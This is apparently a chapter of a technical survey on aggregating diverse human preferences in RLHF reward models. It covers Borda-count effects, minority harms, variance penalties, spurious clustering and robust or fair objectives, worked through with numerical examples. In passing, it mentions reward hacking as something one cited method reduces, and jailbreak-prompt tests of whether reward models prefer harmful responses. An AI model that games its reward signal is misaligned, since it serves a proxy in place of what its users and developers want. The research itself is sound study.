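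## What goes wrong when disagreement is misattributed

Researchers can apply both a filter that removes minority votes and a fairness method that gives them extra weight to the same data, but at least one will be a mistake. Filtering or pooling overrides some people's preferences if people really differ, while the fairness method treats votes as the views of a minority group that doesn't exist if people are only inconsistent.

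### A majority that cares less

Suppose 60% of people gain 2 from getting answer A instead of B, and the other 40% lose 5. The average effect of choosing A is $0.6 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 5 = -0.8$, so B is better on average. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first group picks A 88% of the time and the second group 0.7% of the time, which gives A 53% of the votes. A reward model fitted to the pooled votes therefore scores A 0.12 higher than B.

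With a light KL penalty ($\tau = 0.1$) and a reference model that gives both answers equally often, the policy answers A 78% of the time. Compared with always answering B, each member of the majority gains 1.6 and each member of the minority loses 3.9. Since 85% of the votes for B come from the minority, a developer who reads those votes as errors by people who slightly prefer A is mostly wrong.

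*Distortion of AI Alignment* measures such losses by dividing the best achievable average utility by the policy's average utility. If B is worth 5 to everyone, and A is worth 7 to a 60% majority and nothing to the minority, a policy that always answers A has a ratio of 5 to 4.2, or 1.19.

### Why pooled votes produce a Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) explains what a pooled reward model learns when its inputs leave out some of what influences the annotators. The paper calls this missing information "hidden context", which can be the annotator's identity, a passing mood or the instructions the annotator followed.

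Let $p(a,c)$ be the share of votes that response $a$ wins against response $c$, and suppose the dataset compares every pair equally often. At the best fit, the derivative of the training loss with respect to each response's reward is zero. Leaving out regularization, this means that

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(\hat r(a) - \hat r(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c).$$

The left side is the sum of the win rates that the model predicts for $a$, and the right side is the sum of the win rates that $a$ achieved. The left side rises with $\hat r(a)$, so responses with higher totals get higher rewards. Dividing the total by the number of responses gives the Borda count, up to a constant for comparing a response with itself. The Borda count is a voting rule that scores candidates by their positions on voters' ballots.

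If each person always picks the response they prefer, a response's Borda count is its average percentile in people's own rankings. A percentile barely reflects how much someone loves or hates an extreme response. Siththaranjan and colleagues regard this as a mixed result. It gives too little weight to a minority with a lot at stake, but they warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

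They also prove that the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, under a mild further condition. The differences in utility between two responses are then symmetric around their average. In the example above they are lopsided, because 60% of people are 2.8 above the average and 40% are 4.2 below it. If half the population instead gained 3 from A and the other half lost 1, the differences would be symmetric, and A would get 61% of the votes with an average benefit of 1. Treating the disagreement as noise would then not harm the ranking, even though the two halves want opposite answers.

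### Summaries that few people want

Shirali and colleagues give an example with three groups of equal size that want summaries of different lengths. The last two rows of the table follow from their numbers.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the first group | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for the second group | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for the third group | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
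| Average share of votes against the other two lengths | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

Medium-length summaries have the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count. Against short summaries, they win most of the votes of the first and third groups, though neither group cares much about the difference. The second group cares three times as much, but its votes carry no extra weight.

The pooled reward model favors medium-length summaries by only 0.013. At $\tau = 0.1$, with a reference model that produces all three lengths equally often, the pooled policy writes medium-length summaries 36% of the time, whereas a policy trained on the average reward would do so 2% of the time. The pooled policy's main fault is that it hardly distinguishes between the lengths, although two of the groups have strong preferences about length.

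Shirali and colleagues call this mediocrity promotion, a name that fits only if the average reward is the right target. If we take the rewards in the table at face value, max-min would also always choose medium, because it is the only length that gives the third group any reward.

### Evidence from surveys and simulated annotators

To see how often pooling could matter in practice, Shirali and colleagues analyzed 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They grouped respondents by party leaning and inferred each group's rewards from the share of its members who chose each option. They calculated whether a different mix of alternatives could change the Borda ranking of the options, which cannot happen if everyone shares one reward function.

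The ranking could change for 306 questions (20%), and the top option for 136. In half of the cases where the ranking could change, it did so after less than 23% of the sampling probability moved from one set of options to another. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The Borda count put "not too likely" first, although every group ranked it second or third. The average reward put "not at all likely" first.

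The researchers searched for the smallest change that would reorder the options, so these figures show what could happen under an unfavorable mix, not that a fifth of pooled rankings are wrong. Shirali and colleagues report that the Borda count and the average reward agreed on most questions, possibly because the parties often gave similar answers. The method also treats every split within a party as noise around one shared reward, so it would miss any differences between members of the same party.

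In a second experiment, Shirali and colleagues relabeled the HH-RLHF dataset using three simulated types of user: one preferred long texts, one short and one medium-length. They trained Llama-3-8B and measured how often it ranked test pairs in the same order as the average reward of the three types.

| Source of each label | Reward model | Policy trained with DPO |
|---|---|---|
| One type chosen at random | 89.6% | 67.4% |
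| All three types, voting until they agreed | 93.9% | 71.7% |

Unanimous votes are useful because they reflect how strongly each type feels. The chance that everyone picks A is the product of their individual chances, so under the Bradley-Terry model the odds of a unanimous A over a unanimous B depend on the sum of the reward gaps. In the first example, there are five equally common types, three that gain 2 from A and two that lose 5. The gaps add up to −4, so B wins 98% of the unanimous rounds, but only about one round in 590 would be unanimous.

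The 4.3-point improvement combines the effect of avoiding pooling with the effect of less noisy labels, since each label in the second row took at least three votes and often many more. A fairer comparison would have given the pooled method the same number of votes. The types were also simulated, so the result depends on how different the researchers made them.

### Penalizing answers because people disagree

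Ensemble penalties do further harm if developers apply them to disagreement between people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. Training on pooled votes therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which slightly helps most users and badly hurts those who need the money.

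Suppose a general answer is worth 1 to everyone, while an answer that covers the grant is worth 0.5 to 80% of users and 6 to the other 20%. The second answer has a higher mean (1.6), but its variance is 4.84. It scores below the general answer if we subtract even an eighth of the variance from the mean, or if we score each answer by its minimum. Choosing the general answer then makes one user in five lose 5 so that the others can gain 0.5. Caution could be reasonable if the same numbers were instead reward models' estimates of one true reward.

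A penalty on disagreement can also protect a minority. Suppose a third answer is worth 2.7 to 80% of users and −2.8 to the rest, who find it offensive. It has the same mean and variance as the answer about the grant, so a variance penalty scores the two alike. Scoring each answer by its minimum distinguishes them (−2.8 against 0.5) but still ranks both below the general answer.

Siththaranjan and colleagues come closest to testing this. They trained reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each response. Their training data was HH-RLHF, in which some annotators compared responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They then tested the models on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response in 25.1% of pairs. One of the new models preferred it in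 32.1% of pairs when it ranked responses by their mean score, but in only 13.4% when it ranked them by the bottom 1% of the predicted distribution. With both rankings, it judged helpfulness correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

Caution worked well here because the researchers wanted to avoid the contested responses. The helpfulness test used ordinary prompts and averaged over annotators, so it couldn't measure how caution affects people who value a contested answer, such as a nurse asking about lethal doses. No one appears to have directly measured what these people lose.

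*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* lowers a reward during training as annotators disagree more about it. It assumes that the reward's expected error is bounded by a quantity that grows with this disagreement. The assumption fails when people disagree but each accurately reports what they want. The method cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in tests, but the feedback came from three synthetic annotators, so the tests included no real minority that the discount could harm.

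*SP^2DPO* (2026), a variant of direct preference optimization that uses language models as annotators, proposes a better-targeted safeguard. It reduces a pair's influence on training when the same annotator's judgment of the pair changes with the wording of the prompt, so it penalizes an annotator's instability rather than differences between annotators. The paper presents the safeguard as optional and doesn't evaluate it exhaustively.

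### Groups made of noise

The opposite error is to treat noise as a difference between people. In the uniform population, everyone gains 0.405 more from A than from B but picks A only 60% of the time. Suppose a developer gives each person one vote, splits them into those who picked A and those who picked B, and trains a reward model on each group. Everyone in a group voted the same way, so the two models look as if they came from the divided population.

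If each model scores its group's choice 1 and the other answer 0, an even mix of A and B maximizes the group-level minimum, as it did for the divided population. Always answering A would have given everyone 0.405 more than always answering B, but the mix gives them only half that gain. Nobody benefits from the mix, because the people in the B group prefer A too. If the reference model already gave the two answers equally often, training has not improved on it.

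The error does more harm when people's preferences are stronger. If everyone picks A 95% of the time, their gain from A is 2.94, and the few who happened to pick B form a group that makes up 5% of the population. The minimum doesn't depend on group size, so the policy is still an even mix, and everyone now loses 1.47.

Clustering like MaxMin-RLHF's, which assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices, can unintentionally group people by their votes alone. If each person has voted once, between A and B, and two models start out slightly different, the method will assign everyone who chose A to one model and everyone who chose B to the other. Retraining then makes each model more extreme, and the groups never change.

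Noise can be mistaken for a difference in preference even when each person votes several times. Suppose many annotators with identical preferences each judge ten pairs of responses, and on each pair they have a 60% chance of picking the longer one. By luck, some pick it nine times and others only three. An algorithm that sorts annotators into two groups can put everyone who picked the longer response at least six times in one group and everyone else in the other. The first group picked the longer response 70% of the time and the second 44%, so the first group's reward model favors longer responses and the second's favors shorter ones.

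A few new answers from the same people would expose the mistake, because both groups would go back to picking the longer response 60% of the time. The two-group model has a lower average loss than a single model on the original votes (0.64 against 0.67), but a higher loss on the new votes (0.71 against 0.67). In the one-vote example, developers would need to ask the same question again after a long enough gap. Testing the groups on new annotators doesn't help if the algorithm uses the same votes to assign people to groups and to measure its accuracy.

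Differences among reward models can also be mistaken for differences among people. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the disagreement in their ensemble reflects "meaningful variance in learned preferences", but all ten models learned from the same labels. Treating each model as representing a different group would mistake the effects of different starting weights for differences between groups. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains several reward models together so that the share of models preferring a response matches the share of annotators who chose it. With eight models per dataset, it found that the models had distinct preferences. But distinct models are not evidence of distinct groups of people. An ensemble in which about 60% of the models favor A and the rest favor B could match a 60–40 split whether every annotator had a 60% chance of choosing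 A or 60% of annotators consistently preferred A and the rest preferred B.

### Whether more data helps

More votes of the same kind make the first error worse. Suppose 60% of people gain 2 from choosing A over B and 40% lose 5, so B is better on average. If 11 people vote once each, B wins a majority nearly a quarter of the time by luck. With 10,000 voters, A almost always wins. The reward model therefore becomes more certain of a ranking that is wrong by average utility, and only information about who cast which votes, or how much they care, could correct it.

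More data would reduce the second error only if developers collected more votes from each annotator. If they instead added annotators with ten votes each, the false groups would still pick the longer response 70% and 44% of the time, though measured more precisely. With 100 votes from each annotator, those rates would be about 64% and 56%, so both reward models would favor the longer response and max-min would have no conflict to resolve.

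### Whether an evaluation would notice

Developers usually test a reward model on held-out votes from the same pool of annotators, and the first error raises its score on this test. In the example with gains of 2 and losses of 5, a model that favors A predicts 53% of new votes correctly, while one that favors B predicts 47%.

Results from Chakraborty and colleagues show that average accuracy can hide poor performance on a minority group. Their reward model trained with the majority and minority groups at a ratio of ten to one did worse than chance on the minority's choices. But on a test set with the same ratio, the model's overall accuracy would be 68.9%, slightly better than the 68.6% of the model trained on equal groups.

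Hate speech classifiers have a similar problem. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that, on posts that divided the annotators, roughly 70% of the models' predictions matched the majority label and only 30% matched any annotator in the minority. Training on soft labels, which record how the votes split, made no significant difference. If the models were scored against majority labels, that 70% would count as correct and the rest as mistakes.

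Reporting the score of the worst-off group can reveal the first error, but it hides the second. In the uniform population, switching from always answering A to the even mix raises the B group's apparent reward from 0 to 0.5, so the policy looks fairer even though it is worse for everyone.

The even mix does lose when new annotators compare it with a policy that always answers A. The two policies give the same answer half the time, and the mix wins 40% of the remaining comparisons, so its win rate is 45% if identical answers count as half a win. But its win rate would also be 45% in the divided population, where the mix does help the smaller camp. A developer who expects fairness to lower the win rate could therefore accept the result in either case.

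## Objectives that handle error and difference separately

Worst-case optimization over a single set of reward functions treats them all alike, whether they differ because there is too little data or because people want different things. A two-level objective gives each group of people its own set. It first makes a conservative estimate of how well a policy serves each group, then weighs the groups against one another.

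### Caution within groups, fairness between them

For each group $g$, let $\mathcal R_g$ be the set of reward functions that remain plausible given that group's data. The group's cautious value $L_g$ is the lowest average reward that any function in the set assigns to the policy. Training maximizes a combination of these values:

$$L_g(\pi) = \min_{r\in\mathcal R_g} \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)], \qquad \max_\pi \Big[\min_{w\in\mathcal W} \sum_g w_g L_g(\pi) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big].$$

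Here $\mathcal W$ is a set of weightings of the groups. As before, it can range from the population shares alone, which give the average, to every possible weighting, which gives the minimum.

Evidence can settle the sets $\mathcal R_g$, which should shrink as a group supplies more comparisons. How implausible a function must be before developers drop it is a decision about risk. Choosing $\mathcal W$ and which groups to count are ethical decisions that no amount of preference data can settle. The fairness step also needs every group's rewards on a common scale, which comparisons alone don't provide.

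If developers split the uniform population into two groups at random, both groups' sets settle around the same reward gap and the policy favors A under any fairness rule, so the unnecessary split does little harm. In the divided population, the two camps' sets stay apart, and the policy depends on the fairness rule. If developers used the votes to form the groups, the objective can't correct the grouping unless they estimate each group's rewards from fresh votes.

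Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, give an algorithm of this kind in which every annotator is a group of one. It estimates a reward function for each of $N$ people, builds a joint confidence set around the estimates, and combines the rewards for each response with

$$\mathrm{Agg}_\alpha(r_1,\dots,r_N) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N e^{\alpha r_i}\Big).$$

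With $\alpha = -1/\beta$, this is the effective reward from the discussion of ensembles, so it again ranges from the average to the minimum. But $\alpha$ now sets how much priority the worse-off get, while a separate confidence set accounts for uncertainty in the estimates. The policy maximizes the worst-case combined reward over that set, minus the combined reward of a reference.

Park and colleagues prove an upper bound on how far the policy can fall short of a chosen target policy. One part of the bound shrinks as the total number of comparisons grows, because people share a set of learned features, but another part shrinks only as each person answers more questions. Subtracting the reference doesn't solve the zero point problem either, because a constant added to one person's rewards cancels out when $\alpha = 0$ but can change the policy at any other value.

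### From the average to the minimum

*Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2023) analyzes only the fairness step. The uncertainty set contains weightings of groups, and each group's utility is known. In the paper's version of Rawls's thought experiment, a designer proposes a society and an adversary picks the weighting that makes that society look worst.

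Suppose every group must keep at least a fraction $\gamma$ of its usual weight. Cousins proves that the designer then maximizes $\gamma$ times the average plus $1-\gamma$ times the minimum. If two groups make up 80% and 20% of users and have values of 1.9 and 1.5, the average is 1.82 and the minimum is 1.5. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the combined value is 1.66.

These mathematical results show how one formula can serve two purposes. Developers may allow a range of weightings because they don't know whether a minority makes up 10% or 30% of users, or because they want to give the worst-off priority. A census would remove the first reason but not the second. Cousins notes that robustness and fairness are closely related but not the same, since some of the rules also follow from principles of fairness that don't mention uncertainty.

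### A group that looks worst-off because little is known about it

Uncertainty can affect the fairness step even with separate sets. Suppose the current policy's value to each group is estimated on a common scale. Group 1 has supplied 10,000 comparisons, and its estimate is 2.0 ± 0.1. Group 2 has supplied 100, and its estimate is 2.5 ± 1.0. The lower bounds are 1.9 and 1.5, so a rule that protects the group with the lowest bound gives priority to group 2, although group 2 is probably better off. If the margins are 95% intervals and the errors are normal, the chance that group 2 is really worse off is about 16%.

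The table shows what happens if developers can transfer value from one group to the other at a one-to-one rate and the margins stay the same.

| Policy | Estimates (group 1, group 2) | Lower bounds (group 1, group 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 2.0, 2.5 | 1.9, 1.5 |
| Highest minimum of the lower bounds | 1.8, 2.7 | 1.7, 1.7 |
| Highest minimum of the estimates | 2.25, 2.25 | 2.15, 1.25 |

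Maximizing the lowest bound takes 0.2 from the group that is probably worse off, because the objective uses a minimum both within and across groups. The lowest of the groups' lowest values is the lowest value in all the sets together, so the two-level objective reduces to worst-case optimization over a single set. Averaging the groups' lower bounds avoids the problem in this example, because subtracting fixed margins of 0.1 and 1.0 doesn't change which policy has the highest average.

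Collecting more data from group 2 would help most. If its estimate stays at 2.5, its lower bound will exceed 1.9 once the margin falls below 0.6. That takes about 280 comparisons in total, 180 more than it has now, which is few compared with the 10,000 from group 1. More comparisons from group 1 would only raise that group's lower bound. However, if the two groups are equally well off, group 2 will tend to look worse off until it has supplied about as many comparisons as group 1.

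When more data aren't available, developers can use the estimates to decide which group has priority and keep the lower bounds for choosing responses within each group. Groups then no longer gain priority just because they are poorly measured, but the lowest of several noisy estimates still tends to be too low. If ten groups are equally well off and each estimate has a standard error of 1, the lowest will be about 1.5 too low on average. Moving uncertain estimates towards the overall average reduces this error, but it assumes that small groups resemble everyone else, which brings back some of the harm of pooling.

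Accepting the extra protection makes sense if a bad policy could seriously hurt group 2, as with medical advice. Developers would then be protecting the group against a possible loss, not compensating it for being worst off, and group 1 would get a worse policy as a result. Park and colleagues warn that people may misreport their preferences to influence a shared model. Under this arrangement, they could influence it just by answering fewer questions, since that would get their group more protection.

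For most everyday disputes about style, collecting a few hundred comparisons and then using the estimates seems the better course.

### Variance in the data and variance among models

Some reward models are designed to measure the two sources of disagreement directly. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024), each model predicts a normal distribution for several attributes of a response, such as helpfulness and verbosity. The variance of these distributions is meant to capture randomness in human preferences. Three such models, trained with different seeds, form an ensemble, and the largest gap between their scores measures uncertainty in the models themselves. The method filters out or penalizes responses with high uncertainty, rather than taking a worst case over a formal set.

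The predicted variance is a poor measure of differences between people, partly because Lou and colleagues define it to include one person's changes of mood as well. The training data also contain little of either kind of variation. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected up to five annotations per response but kept only the three that agreed most. They then dropped pairs in which the helpfulness ratings of either response differed by more than 2 points on a five-point scale. They and their data vendor excluded about half of all annotations. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect, partly because of clearer guidelines. The original release contained only average ratings, so it gives a model no examples of two people rating the same response differently.

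An experiment by Lou and colleagues gives further reason for doubt. They used multiplication problems with large numbers to imitate unfamiliar inputs, and the predicted variance rose sharply. The three examples they print, including 233 × 6,124 = 1,426,892, all have correct answers, so people have nothing to disagree about. The variance must come largely from the model's lack of relevant training data, which the ensemble was supposed to detect. One of the paper's two training methods makes this worse because its loss pushes the variance down whatever the data. Lou and colleagues acknowledge this and use the other method, maximum likelihood, to study uncertainty.

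The approach works well for flagging unreliable scores. Predictions with low uncertainty were more accurate on about 2,000 held-out prompts. In repeated rounds of direct preference optimization, training on all the pairs made the policy worse, while training on only the half with the lowest uncertainty produced a better policy than using a recommended alternative reward model. In PPO, penalizing uncertain responses raised the win rate above the 60.2% achieved without the penalty. But the method treats high uncertainty of either kind as a sign of unreliability, so on data that preserved real differences between people, it could discard accurate reports of contested preferences.

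### Choosing less disputed responses

*DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changes how a system picks from several finished responses and leaves the policy unchanged. It models satisfaction with each response as a random variable that covers both differences between people and noise in their ratings. The uncertainty set contains distributions of satisfaction near the observed ratings, with a penalty for distance. This again gives the effective reward, so a response scores lower when its ratings are spread out, whether because people differ or because the ratings are noisy.

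The paper offers two justifications for this caution. The first is statistical: the average is uncertain when there are few ratings, so the method should prefer a response whose average is reliably high. The main penalty in this argument is proportional to $\hat\sigma/\sqrt n$, where $\hat\sigma$ is the spread of $n$ ratings, so a hundred times as many ratings cut it to about a tenth. The second is aversion to disagreement itself, and the resulting penalty doesn't shrink as ratings accumulate. In the earlier example with scores of 2 and −2, the effective reward stays at −0.46 however many people rate the response, while the statistical lower bound approaches the average of 1.2.

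Zou and colleagues tested the method with human ratings on MT-Bench, a set of conversation prompts, with different people choosing and evaluating the responses. The best-performing version finds the responses with nearly the highest effective reward, then picks the one with the smallest spread.

| | Highest average rating | DARC, best version |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score, all prompts | 7.56 | 8.08 |
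| Spread between raters, all prompts | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Mean score, most disputed fifth | 7.62 | 8.34 |
| Spread between raters, most disputed fifth | 1.00 | 0.65 |

A cautious rule surprisingly raised the average, which fits the statistical justification well. Picking the response with the highest average rating from a small group of raters favors responses that were rated highly by chance, especially when ratings vary widely. The results don't show whether people in a minority fared better. Zou and colleagues report better results in the worst 10% of cases, but these are the worst prompts, not the least satisfied people.

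When human ratings aren't available, the method scores slightly reworded versions of a response and uses the spread of those scores. It can also take a soft worst case over several reward models. These two levels of caution reflect the reliability of reward models, not the views of different people. The spread had a rank correlation of 0.65 with human disagreement, or 0.41 after controlling for average reward and length. Zou and colleagues recommend using the spread to find prompts that people should check, not as a calibrated measure of how much people disagree.

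### Training on the preferences a policy serves worst

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, put differences in preference into the uncertainty set and leave estimation error out. A user states how much weight to give each objective, for example 80% to harmlessness and 20% to helpfulness, and the prompt includes these weights. The uncertainty set contains Dirichlet distributions over the possible weights. A Dirichlet distribution can concentrate on balanced weights, on extreme ones or on one objective. During training, an adversary shifts the distribution towards weights that the current policy serves badly, and the policy then trains on weights drawn from it:

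$$\max_\theta \min_{\alpha\in\mathcal A} \; \mathbb{E}_{w\sim\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\Big[\sum_m w_m J_m(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid w))\Big].$$

$\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, $J_m$ is the average reward on objective $m$, and $\alpha$ sets the shape of the distribution within fixed limits. The method treats the reward models as correct, so the adversary can't protect users from the models' errors.

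The adversary uses a smoothed rank of each reward within a batch of responses, so that objectives with larger numbers don't dominate. The average rank is always one half, whatever constant a reward model adds to its scores, which avoids the zero point problem. But with ranks, the adversary can detect only whether responses written for particular weights rank well on the objectives those weights favor, not which users are worst off in absolute terms.

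Lee and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on two assistant datasets and one summarization dataset. On both pairs of objectives in one of the assistant datasets, their method's lowest weighted reward across the tested preferences was higher than any competing method's. Training took 8.95 GPU hours, compared with at least 18.5 for the others. Fixed distributions of weights were less dependable. One that concentrated on balanced weights was the best of three for harmlessness against helpfulness but the worst for humor against helpfulness. The method stayed ahead when new reward models rescored the responses for harmlessness and helpfulness, so it hadn't merely exploited the original reward models. But this test still relied on reward models, so it doesn't show that people who state a preference are happier with the result.

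### Giving different people different answers

If a policy can infer what each user wants and answer accordingly, and the answer affects only that user, the fairness step is unnecessary. This would resolve many of the disagreements over length, format and detail that Zhang, Wang and colleagues found.

Personalization makes estimation harder because each person supplies little data. Park and colleagues reduce the burden by learning a small set of features from everyone and a few weights for each person. Suppose the language model produces 4,000 features, 10 learned combinations of them are enough, and there are 1,000 people. Separate models would need 4 million parameters, while the shared version needs about 50,000. A new user needs only 10 weights, but still has to answer enough questions to determine them. Grouping users requires less data from each person, but adding groups to fit each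 person's preferences better leaves less data for each group.

Letting users state their preferences avoids some of this estimation. Lee and colleagues let users state them as weights in the prompt. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) has a language model score possible responses on several attributes and then picks the one that best matches a target profile. Both methods limit users to attributes developers have chosen. They also assume that users know what they want, which isn't true of someone with no stable preference.

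Personalization can do harm when a question has a correct answer. Park and colleagues contrast asking which smartphone company is the biggest with asking which is best at making phones. People can reasonably get different answers to the second question, but a system that personalized its answer to the first would give some people a false answer because they like it.

Letting users set the weights also fails when an answer affects other people. Lee and colleagues illustrate their format with a user who asks how to make a bomb and whose prompt gives harmlessness a weight of 80%. If users set that weight, a user who might harm others decides how much protection those people get. Developers would have to fix a minimum weight for everyone, and people disagree about what it should be. User-set weights also fail for a text that many people must share, such as a summary for a divided committee, because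 one version has to serve readers who want different things.
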